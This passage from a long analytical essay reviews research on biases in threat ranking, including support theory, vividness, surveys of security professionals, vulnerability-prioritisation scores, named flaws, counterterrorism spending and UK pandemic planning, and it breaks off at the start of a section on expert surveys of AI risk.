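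Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that splitting a problem's branch in two made the problem seem more important, although adding detail within the branches made little difference. A team that lists "phishing by email" and "phishing by phone" separately may therefore give phishing more weight than a team that lists it once.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

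P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If someone divides A into separate parts A₁ and A₂ and names them, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming specific possibilities within a broad category can remind people of ones they had overlooked, or make them seem more important. Suppose a hospital has lost its patient records, and an investigator assigns a support of 3 each to "a cyberattack" and "something else". The judged probability of a cyberattack is then 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If a colleague replaces "something else" with "a fire, a staff error, a failed update or something else", the total support for these alternatives might rise to 5. The judged probability of a cyberattack then falls to 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the hospital.

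In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Students who judged the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. The gap was smaller when students estimated frequencies.

Under the theory, the estimated probabilities of two alternatives add up to 100%, as they should, but separate estimates for more than two can add up to well over 100%. The same mechanism fits the fault-tree results. Removing a branch moves several named causes into "all other problems", where they are no longer named and together get less support than they would if listed separately.

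The inequality doesn't always hold. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming atypical examples could lower the estimate for the whole category. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", probably because the examples drew their attention away from more common illnesses. A long list of obscure AI attacks might likewise make AI attacks as a whole seem less likely.

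### Vividness

In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the common assumption that a vivid message has more influence than a dull one with the same content. Concrete language, photographs and video mostly made no difference to people's judgments. The evidence was stronger when individual case histories were compared with statistics, but the two also give the reader different information, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of vividness.

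One experiment from that period did hold the facts nearly constant. Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) had people read the evidence in an invented drunk-driving trial. In the dull version, the defendant knocked a bowl off a table at a party. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet. The extra detail is irrelevant to how drunk he was. It had no effect on verdicts given straight away, but two days later, people leaned toward whichever side had presented the vivid evidence. This suggests that vividness works partly through memory, so a committee that votes days after its briefings would be more exposed to it than one that votes immediately.

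Taylor and Thompson suggested that laboratory experiments might fail to show an effect of vividness because participants have to pay attention to whatever they are given. Outside the laboratory, people may read a vivid report and never get to the dull ones. A red team with 500 scenarios on its list could do the same.

Blondé and Girandola's 2016 meta-analysis, *Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness*, found that vivid messages were somewhat more persuasive than plain ones on average. Individual experiments help explain why results vary so much. Smith and Shaffer (2000) found that vivid details helped when they fitted the message's main point and hurt when they didn't. Frey and Eagly (1993) found that vivid messages could be less persuasive than plain ones when people weren't made to concentrate, apparently because the vivid parts distracted them from the argument.

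Most of this research measured whether people agreed with a message. A reader may be moved by a story about an attack that locks down a hospital, and support more money for hospitals, without thinking such an attack is any more likely.

### Which effects are well supported

The tendency to overlook causes missing from a list is among the best-supported effects, since it appeared in mechanics as well as students and remained when rival explanations were tested. There is also good evidence that people overcount what they recall easily, and that they rate some detailed events as more likely than the broader events that include them, though psychologists still disagree about whether such ratings are always errors. The claim that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic dangers rests largely on one American dataset, and the effect of vividness is small and unreliable. A team worried about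 bias therefore has more reason to check what its list leaves out than to remove colorful details from its scenarios.

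## Experiments and surveys with security professionals

Security professionals judge threats as part of their job, so they might be less prone to error than the students in most of the laboratory experiments. But they seldom find out whether a judgment was right. An estimated 15% chance of a data theft, for example, could be correct even if no theft happens that year.

### Short and detailed versions of the same threat

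*Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023) reports a survey of 166 professionals in physical and cyber security. Each one imagined being the head of security at a company and estimated how likely two threats were to succeed in the coming year, using a slider from 0 to 100%. Half saw a short version of the first threat and a detailed version of the second, and the other half saw the reverse. The wordings below are those for cyber specialists, and the averages cover everyone:

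| | Short version | Details added | Average, short | Average, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: drug company | Theft of intellectual property | Suspected Chinese groups, targeting COVID-19 research, using deceptive emails | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| Case 2: Fortune 500 company | Ransomware attack | Russian criminals, using a new kind of ransomware, targeting the main business planning system | 56.3% | 57.5% |

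Physical security specialists read similar cases, with insiders instead of emails in case 1 and drug smuggling through a logistics company in case 2.

Chance would not easily explain the 12.5-point difference in case 1, but it could well explain the 1.2-point difference in case 2. Case 1 therefore looks like the conjunction fallacy.

That conclusion holds only if both groups pictured the same company, and they may not have. The short version of case 1 doesn't mention COVID-19, so only readers of the longer version learn that the company does COVID-19 research, which made it an unusually attractive target in 2020. A higher estimate from them would be reasonable. The details in case 2 tell cyber specialists much less about the company, since most large companies have a planning system. The wording could explain why the two cases had different results, even if nobody reasoned badly.

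De Wit and colleagues suggest other explanations. One is that vaccine espionage was in the news during the survey (September 2020 to February 2021), while the threats in case 2 were less prominent. If so, professionals rated a detailed threat higher because they had recently heard about it. The survey didn't vary news coverage separately from the threat, so it can't test this explanation.

Another possibility is that one group simply gave higher numbers. The people who saw the detailed version of case 1 also saw the short version of case 2, so a general tendency to answer high would widen the gap in case 1 and narrow it in case 2. Suppose that detail adds e points in both cases, and that this group's answers run d points higher than the other's:

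e + d = 12.5

e − d = 1.2

Then e is about 7 and d about 6, close to what de Wit and colleagues calculate. But this calculation assumes that detail matters equally in both cases, which is the point in doubt. Everyone also answered case 1 first, so a high answer there may have raised the answer to case 2 and hidden an effect of detail.

In the last question, respondents chose between a broad and a narrow option. A company among the leaders in the race for a COVID-19 vaccine has discovered an attempt to steal information. Is it more likely that organized crime is behind the attack, or that organized crime is behind it and is after COVID-19 research? Of the 165 people who answered, 74.5% chose the second option, including 81.6% of the cyber specialists and 58.8% of the physical security specialists. As with the question about Linda, some may have read the first option as an attack aimed at something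 else. The mistake would also matter little here, because criminals who break into such a company are probably after the vaccine, which makes the two options almost equally likely.

### Disagreement and confidence

The professionals gave widely different answers to identical descriptions. Their answers to the short version of case 1 ranged from 0 to 100%, and the middle half fell between 32.5% and 80%. The standard deviation was 26 points. If the answers roughly followed a normal distribution, two professionals picked at random would differ by about 30 points on average, more than twice the effect of the added details.

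Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the question doesn't specify the company's size or how well it protects itself. People may have answered with their own employer in mind. Asking about a fully described company would show how much disagreement remains.

Averaging more estimates reduces random disagreement but not a shared bias. The average of ten independent estimates would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the average of a hundred about 2.6. But if detail pushes everyone's estimate up by 12.5 points, the average of a hundred estimates is still 12.5 points too high. An organization that relies on one person's judgment would probably gain more from a second and third opinion than from rewording its scenarios. Neutral wording would probably help a large panel more than extra members would.

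About 68% of the professionals felt confident in their likelihood assessments most or all of the time, although only 35% said they knew the exact likelihood that often. A third said they knew it only sometimes or never, yet felt confident at least half the time. More experienced people were slightly more confident and felt less need for further information, while people with more formal education were slightly less confident. De Wit and colleagues see signs of overconfidence in these results, but the survey didn't check any estimates against events, so the experienced professionals may have been right to trust their estimates.

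*Security risk assessment* (2024), de Wit's dissertation bringing these studies together, also examined where professionals get their information. They ranked other experts highest, with personal experience close behind. They ranked scientific publications third for quality but ninth for use. Relying on personal experience makes the availability heuristic more likely, because one career covers only a small and unrepresentative sample of attacks.

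The dissertation also reports a test of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between sure and risky outcomes. Security professionals were as prone to the known biases as laypeople, including when the gambles were about security instead of money. They also tended to prefer reducing the consequences of an attack to reducing its likelihood.

### What professionals mention first

*Individual preferences in security risk decision making* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2021) reports a similar emphasis on consequences in an earlier survey. Security professionals listed, in their own words, the criteria they consider when assessing a risk. Of those who gave usable answers, 87% named at least one kind of impact, such as financial loss or harm to staff, but only 43% named likelihood. De Wit and colleagues suggest that many professionals neglect probability.

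Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first. Someone can leave out likelihood because it seems too obvious to mention and still estimate it carefully at work. The comparison also favors impact, because naming any one of many kinds of impact counted toward the 87%.

The dropout is a bigger problem. Of the 248 people who agreed to take part, 60% left when they reached the open question, and only 95 gave usable answers. The share of all 248 who would have named likelihood could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the others would have, to 79%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the people who stayed may have been more interested in the subject or had more time than those who left.

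Respondents then rated 28 listed criteria one by one and ranked their top ten. Employees' health and safety, which 24% had named unprompted, appeared in 73% of the top tens. De Wit and colleagues conclude that professionals overlook criteria they consider important, and that a simple checklist could help. The finding resembles that of the fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram.

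The jump from 24% to 73% overstates how much people had forgotten, because they gave five or six answers each to the open question but then picked ten criteria from a list of 28. Picking at random would include any given criterion 36% of the time. Health and safety still appeared far more often than that. Likelihood appeared in 34% of the top tens, about the rate expected from random picking, although 92% of people had just rated it very or extremely important.

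The list probably contributed to this, because it had 23 entries for kinds of impact and one for likelihood. A person who cared equally about both could easily fill most of the ten places with impacts. A checklist can remind people of what they have missed, but its author influences the ranking by deciding which subjects get several entries.

### Checking for intruders after an incident

A monitoring experiment published in 2023 tested how people respond to recent incidents when the best response is known. Participants watched for incidents that occurred at random, on average once every 30 seconds. Each check carried a penalty, and so did every second that an incident went unnoticed.

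Suppose a check costs C₁ and someone checks every x seconds, so that checking costs C₁ ÷ x per second. An incident begins, on average, halfway between two checks and therefore goes unnoticed for x ÷ 2 seconds. If each unnoticed second costs C₂ and incidents come every α seconds on average, the damage per second is about C₂x ÷ 2α. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

x = √(2αC₁ ÷ C₂)

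The researchers set the costs so that the intuitive interval between checks, the average time between incidents, would also be the best one. With an average of 30 seconds between incidents, a check therefore costs as much as 15 seconds of unnoticed damage.

A random incident of this kind is just as likely to happen in the next second whether the last one was two seconds or two minutes ago, so a person who knows the average rate should keep checking at regular intervals. Participants instead changed their checking pattern in response to recent incidents. They also monitored less well when the system had better protection, though this didn't cancel out the benefit of the protection.

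This is clearer evidence of a recency effect than a security team's reaction to a real attack would be, because the latest incident in the experiment did not help predict the next one. Real intrusions often do, so checking more often after one can be sensible. The experiment also concerned how often to look for one kind of incident, whereas a team choosing among threats has to decide which ones to look for.

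### Biases in people who attack systems

Researchers have also looked for biases in attackers, partly because defenders might exploit those biases. Gutzwiller, Ferguson-Walter and Fugate (2019), in *Are Cyber Attackers Thinking Fast and Slow?*, analyzed what a small group of red-teamers said aloud as they worked. They found signs of confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (staying too close to a first impression or number). The red-teamers also sometimes relied on a single good clue and ignored the rest. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since simple rules can work as well as complicated ones when information is poor.

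A later analysis, *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* (Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues, 2024), used data from 139 professionals who had taken part in a two-day experiment on deceiving attackers. It found confirmation bias and framing effects (different responses to the same facts when they are presented differently). Both analyses were exploratory and reused data from earlier experiments, so their findings need confirmation in experiments designed to test them.

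*Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, a 2026 conference paper by Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, reports such an experiment on a bias closer to threat assessment, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Thirty-three skilled attackers tried to steal files from a simulated company network with two recently updated servers. One had a plausible recent flaw. The other ran old software unlikely to be found on an updated machine, which should have made the attackers suspicious.

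Each attacker completed two sessions, and in one of them the suspicious server also held about 20 decoy files that resembled the target. The median number of interactions with that server was 104 with the decoys and 40 without them. But the attackers stole about the same number of real target files in both sessions. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about base rate neglect didn't predict their behavior.

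Attackers who find files that look like their target have a good reason to keep looking, whether or not they neglect base rates. Even visiting the suspicious server isn't clearly an error. Of the 23 attackers who later answered questions about base rates, most knew that such software was rare on updated machines. But they had already found it on this one, so their choice depended on whether it was a trap or a neglected program, and on how easy it was to try.

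The largest dataset comes from picoCTF, an educational website where people solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions*, Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) analyzed 525,771 submissions from 26,716 users, more than half of them students. They counted a wrong answer as availability bias when the user had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format, usually without the standard label and brackets. These errors made up about 2% of a puzzle's wrong answers on average, and 0.63% or less for half the puzzles.

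Forgetting the brackets could just as well be carelessness. Carreira and colleagues argue that players submit the text they have just decoded because it is foremost in their minds. But they also describe the bracketed format as the one players know best, which should make players less likely to forget the brackets. In any case, a formatting mistake is not evidence of how likely someone thinks an event is.

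They also looked for the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of the effort already spent on it. The odds of success roughly halved with each additional wrong answer, yet many people kept trying. On a practice website, where the aim is to learn and another attempt has almost no downside, continuing may be sensible.

Even well-supported findings about attackers wouldn't show that defenders choose the wrong threats, because the two make different kinds of decisions. An attacker on a network picks the next step toward a fixed goal and often learns within minutes whether it worked, while a defender divides a year's budget among threats that may never occur. For an AI red team, the attacker studies are more relevant to how it carries out a test, for instance whether it gives up on a fruitless line of attack, than to how it chooses which tests to run.

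If criminals are biased toward methods they have recently heard about, those methods become more likely after a news report. A defender who then moves them up the list may be right to do so, even though it looks like bias.

### What a direct test would look like

The 2021 survey ranked criteria, and the 2023 survey asked how likely two imaginary threats were. None of the experiments or surveys above had security professionals rank a set of threats and then compared the ranking with a sound standard. De Wit and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, conferences and their own contacts, so their percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

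A more direct test would give professionals a five-year log of incidents and ask them to divide a testing budget among the threats. The latest incidents would be voice-cloning frauds for a randomly chosen half and ransomware attacks for the other half. Both logs would have the same totals, and everyone would be told that the underlying rates had not changed. If each group spent more on the threat that appeared last in its log, that would show a recency effect in the ranking itself. A second version could test for vividness by presenting one threat as a story and the other as a table, then swapping them.

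Security professionals who allocate an imaginary budget in an experiment still lose nothing if they choose badly. Records of which software flaws organizations fixed first, and which ones attackers then used, show decisions with real consequences, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused those decisions.

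## What security teams and governments prioritized, compared with what happened

The best records for this comparison cover software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into computers. A public list, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each newly reported flaw a number, and several organizations track which flaws attackers later use. A company with thousands of unfixed flaws has to choose which to fix first, much as a red team with thousands of scenarios has to choose which to examine.

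By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs (publicly listed software flaws) that year, while another count stood at 97,664 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Either figure is about twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

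Attackers use very few published security flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identifies 495 flaws first seen in attacks in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number published in the same months, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 495 seem to include flaws from earlier years, so 1.4% isn't quite the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. Because the number of published flaws has risen sharply, the ratio can also fall without a drop in attacks. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

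### Severity scores, forecasts and lists of exploited flaws

Security teams mainly use three public guides to decide which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not on how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to publish a daily probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days, but it doesn't measure potential damage. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used, which US federal civilian agencies must fix by a deadline.

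In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS and EPSS on equal terms. They reconstructed the scores each new flaw had 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days.

| | Flaws from 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Flaws from January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
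| Picks allowed | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Expected from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025, although a team following it would still have handled about 120 flaws for each one that reached KEV. Neither system's picks included 21 of the 40. The 2026 result doesn't show clearly which system did better, because it rests on 11 flaws and on how CVSS ties were broken. CVSS gives so many flaws the same high score that 1,678 of its 1,919 picks in 2025 came from a group tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by choosing the flaws published earliest. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught between 3 and 9 in 2025, still fewer than EPSS, and between 1 and 5 in 2026.

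Waiting 30 days makes the scores more informative. One flaw in the study had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% at 30 days, and it reached KEV in March 2026. But attackers exploit many flaws sooner than that. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30, more than twice as many as it added later, and Martinuz and Ceravolo left those 92 out because there was nothing left to predict. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found a similar gap, since 275 of the 1,226 flaws then in KEV had no EPSS score from before they were listed.

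The comparison changes completely with the definition of "exploited". Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, tested simple rules on 28,377 flaws, 90 of which security companies had described attackers using in public reports. They set their results beside those of the EPSS developers, who used attack activity picked up by commercial sensors:

| Rule | Exploited flaws caught (company reports) | Flagged flaws that were exploited (company reports) | Exploited flaws caught (sensors) | Flagged flaws that were exploited (sensors) |
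|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 90.0% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 3.9% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 48.9% | 4.9% | 82.0% | 45.5% |
| Listed in KEV | 86.7% | 74.3% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

KEV includes nearly all the exploited flaws that appear in company reports but almost none of those that sensors detect. Companies report the kind of attack that also gets a flaw into KEV, whereas sensors pick up attempts of every kind. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by the EPSS developers, counts almost 8,000 flaws targeted by such attempts in a single month. Many of those attempts matter little to most organizations. According to Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than a tenth of organizations, and 38% of attempts target flaws more than ten years old.

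KEV also has an unfair advantage in the first two columns, because Shimizu and Hashimoto used the list as it stood at the end of the study period, after CISA had added flaws because attackers were using them. Shimizu and Hashimoto recommend a combined rule (in KEV or above the EPSS threshold, and with a CVSS score of at least 7), which caught 77 of the 90. KEV alone caught 78 and flagged about an eighth as many flaws as the combined rule.

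A more practical problem with the CVSS rule is that it flagged 16,182 flaws, or 57% of the total. Companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month, according to research that *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* cites. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which gives the EPSS developers' own figures, reports that a team can catch about three quarters of the exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws if it chooses them with EPSS, or 51% if it chooses them with CVSS. That test covers all published flaws and uses the sensor definition, so it's unsurprising that EPSS looks better there than in the independent tests.

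Severity is of some use in setting priorities. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (Allodi and Massacci, 2017) used data from 2009 to 2012 to compare attacked flaws with other flaws from the same year in the same type of software. Attackers mostly chose flaws that were easy to exploit, and accepted moderate difficulty only when the impact was high. A rule that multiplied impact by ease of exploitation selected 8,308 flaws and separated attacked from unattacked ones slightly better than a CVSS threshold of 4, which selected 13,715.

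The availability heuristic isn't needed to explain why a company would fix hundreds of flaws that are severe but unattractive to attackers. The threshold of 4 comes from the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, so the company may be satisfying an auditor. It may also have lacked a better guide, since daily EPSS scores only began in January 2021. Neglect of probability, which de Wit and colleagues suspected in their survey of professionals, would also lead to the same fixes.

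### Named and heavily reported flaws

In 2014, researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. They called it Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website. Others copied the idea, giving later flaws names such as Shellshock, Badlock, Spectre and Meltdown. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, points out in its guidance *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* that this attention can force software makers to change their priorities, even though a name doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous.

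Most of the security chiefs interviewed for Tenable's *Stop the Presses* had seen news coverage disrupt their normal work. They knew that coverage was a poor guide to technical risk, but executives, customers and regulators were asking questions. A manager may therefore judge a famous flaw's danger correctly and still fix it first because people are asking about it.

It is harder to show that named flaws get fixed sooner. The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) reports figures from the security company Secunia, which blamed media hype for distorting software makers' priorities. Software makers patched 600 products within 40 days of Heartbleed, but only 75 after another OpenSSL flaw that August, which Secunia considered comparably severe. However, they patched 800 after a third flaw, from June. The numbers also depend on how many products contained each flaw.

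Red Hat, which sells software built on open-source code, takes the opposite view. One of its security staff argues in a blog post that naming vulnerabilities doesn't get them fixed faster, and notes that more than 200,000 devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed in 2017. That figure doesn't show whether the publicity helped, because we don't know how many devices would have been vulnerable without it.

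Better-controlled studies exist, but they measure slightly different things. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that public disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. It also found that severe flaws got patches sooner. But public disclosure differs from mainstream news coverage, and customers still have to install the patch.

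Durumeric and colleagues ran a randomized experiment for *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). About three weeks after the flaw became public, they wrote to half of the operators whose servers were still vulnerable. By the time they contacted the other half, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. Many operators had not acted despite some of the heaviest coverage a flaw has ever had, and a direct message helped.

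Public attention to a flaw carries some information about its danger. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* found that fixing flaws mentioned on Twitter reduced risk more efficiently than following CVSS scores, about twice as well according to Infosecurity Magazine. However, the simulation measured risk with EPSS scores, which estimate the likelihood of exploitation, rather than with actual attacks. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) warns that methodological errors had inflated the accuracy of earlier predictions, including those based on social media. EPSS has used web mentions as an input since its fourth version.

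People may discuss a flaw because attackers are already using it, or because it affects popular software. Attackers may also exploit a flaw because they saw it discussed. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before it became public, but attempts began less than 24 hours afterwards.

A less famous case followed the same course in November 2026. VulnCheck published dozens of flaws in OpenEMR, which stores patient records for an estimated 100,000 medical providers, and set up decoy copies of the software. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the CVE list. By 4 December, CISA had not added any OpenEMR flaw to KEV. Attackers evidently watch new entries, including those for flaws that get little publicity.

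Publishing code that exploits a software flaw seems to matter more than giving the flaw a name. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, which a security company commissioned, used data from nearly 500 organizations. When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. Organizations did not fix these flaws faster. They took 63 days, compared with 53 days for other flaws. The researchers concluded that early publication helps attackers. But they compared different flaws, and people may be more likely to publish code early when the software's maker is slow to respond.

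Unreliable dates also weaken all such work. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 59 flaws with evidence of exploitation before evidence of a patch, but for 50 of them the exploitation date was only the day a catalog listed the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separates attacks that came before disclosure from those that came after, which is a sensible first step because publicity can't have caused the earlier attacks. To isolate the effect of naming a flaw, researchers would also have to match named and unnamed flaws on severity, number of installations and available attack code. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a team that prioritizes a famous flaw is overreacting or correctly expecting its fame to attract more attackers.

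### Counterterrorism after September 2001

Governments have fewer and larger events to learn from. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent far more on preventing terrorism at home. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart put the increase at about $75 billion a year in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), and asked how many attacks that money would have to prevent in order to pay for itself. They assumed that the extra measures removed 45% of the risk, which gives

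attacks per year needed to break even = extra spending ÷ (loss per attack × 0.45)

Mueller and Stewart calculated how many attacks the increase in US homeland security spending after 9/11 would have to prevent to be justified. If each attack cost $100 million, roughly the damage they thought the failed 2010 car bomb in New York's Times Square might have done, the spending would have to prevent 1,667 a year, or more than four a day. They concluded that the spending was excessive and accused officials of fixating on worst cases and neglecting probability.

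The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack. By the same formula, attacks costing $200 billion, about the scale of September 2001, would have to occur about once every 14 months, while a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion would have to occur only once every 30 years. Few people think such a nuclear attack is that likely, but nobody has a base rate for it. Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated from worldwide records that the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 2001 in the preceding four decades had been between 11% and 35%. On that evidence, an analyst would have been wrong to dismiss the possibility in 2000 because it had never happened, or to expect in 2002 that another would happen every year.

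A common objection to Mueller and Stewart is that few attacks occurred because the spending worked. Their method partly addresses this, since they consider how many attacks there would have been without the extra measures, and thousands a year is hard to believe. How much the measures reduced the risk remains uncertain, because the 45% reduction is an assumption. Defenders of the spending can also argue that a large attack does harm beyond deaths and ruined buildings, such as public fear or a war fought in response. Mueller and Stewart would count some of that as harm caused by overreacting.

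Their work on aviation is more useful for choosing among measures. In a 2008 article, they estimated that strengthening cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while putting armed air marshals on flights cost about $180 million. US regulators usually accept between $1 million and $10 million. These estimates also depend on judgments about how much each measure helps, but only a very large error would reverse the order. Both measures were responses to the same vivid attack, so vividness alone can't explain why only one was good value.

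Rules at airport checkpoints tended to follow the latest plot. In December 2001, a man tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe, and US passengers were soon taking off their shoes. Limits on liquids followed a 2006 plot to use liquid explosives. After a passenger hid a bomb in his underwear in 2009, the government sped up the rollout of body scanners. This looks like a recency effect, though a plot also reveals a gap in screening that others could exploit.

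How long the rules lasted is the stronger sign of a problem. The United States dropped the general shoe rule only in 2025. Under the updating model described earlier, years without an attack should lower the risk estimate again, unless the rule itself was preventing shoe bombings. Fear of blame explains the delay better than the availability heuristic does, because memories of the shoe bomber had faded long before. Officials may lose their jobs if an attack comes shortly after they end a rule, but keeping a useless rule only wastes a few minutes of other people's time. Better scanners had also made the rule easier to drop by 2025, so its end doesn't show which motive had led officials to keep it.

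### The United Kingdom's plan for an influenza pandemic

The UK government ranks emergencies in a National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the scenario's likelihood and impact and place it on a risk matrix.

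The method keeps officials from planning for an asteroid every time they discuss the weather. But each risk gets a single scenario, and everything depends on where its author draws the line between plausible and highly unlikely. The 2017 register had two entries for new diseases:

| | Reasonable worst case in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Half the population ill, 20,000 to 750,000 deaths |
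| Emerging infectious disease | Several thousand people ill, up to 100 deaths |

Covid-19, caused by a new coronavirus, belonged in the second row and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The register had allowed for a disaster of that size, but had listed it under influenza.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main strategy, which dated from 2011, dealt with influenza. It focused on coping with the effects of a pandemic and included little on stopping the spread, so officials had no developed plans for a lockdown or for mass testing and contact tracing. The Inquiry also criticized advisers for groupthink.

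Putting influenza first was reasonable. It had caused four pandemics since 1918, whereas the SARS coronavirus had killed about 800 people worldwide in 2003 and nobody in the UK. Recency doesn't explain the choice, because the latest influenza pandemic, in 2009, was mild and killed fewer than 500 people in the UK. A government that overweighted the latest event would have moved influenza down.

The figure of 100 deaths is much harder to defend. It fits what SARS had done, but a new virus might not behave like SARS, whose victims were most infectious when they were already visibly ill and therefore easier to isolate. The planners seem to have treated the worst outbreak of this kind they had seen as roughly the worst that could happen, like the people on flood plains in the research Yudkowsky cites. The availability heuristic could explain this, but so could the form, which required one scenario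 per risk and already had the very large pandemic in a different row.

After a small outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. This helped South Korea to test far more people in early 2020 than most countries could, although in 2016 the change might have looked like an overreaction to a recent scare.

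The UK chose its scenarios poorly, and it also prepared too little for the one it ranked highest, an influenza pandemic. A large exercise called Cygnus rehearsed that scenario in 2016 and produced 22 lessons, but by June 2020 officials had fully dealt with only eight of them. The Inquiry found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic work. A better ranking would not have changed the incentives behind this, because the no-deal preparations had a fixed date and ministers' attention, while a pandemic might not arrive until long after everyone involved had changed jobs.

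The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including how to prevent them. It did so knowing which virus had caused the pandemic. If influenza had an 80% chance of causing the next pandemic, planners were right to rank it first, even though there was a 20% chance that something else would cause it. One pandemic can't show whether 80% was too high. But planners could have challenged the limit of 100 deaths in 2017, without hindsight, by asking what a coronavirus would do if it spread before people felt ill.

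## Evidence on how AI risks are ranked

Many of the harms people fear from AI have not happened yet, so researchers can seldom check a ranking of AI risks against events, as they can with a ranking of software flaws. Instead, they have surveyed experts, run experiments on the public and collected news reports of harm.

### The MIT-led survey of experts

The most detailed ranking comes from Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

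For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. These are the levels for deaths and money:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None, but some serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
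| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this twice. In the first scenario, companies and governments carry on as they are, and in the second they take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. Five risks had the highest average severity in the first scenario:

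| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
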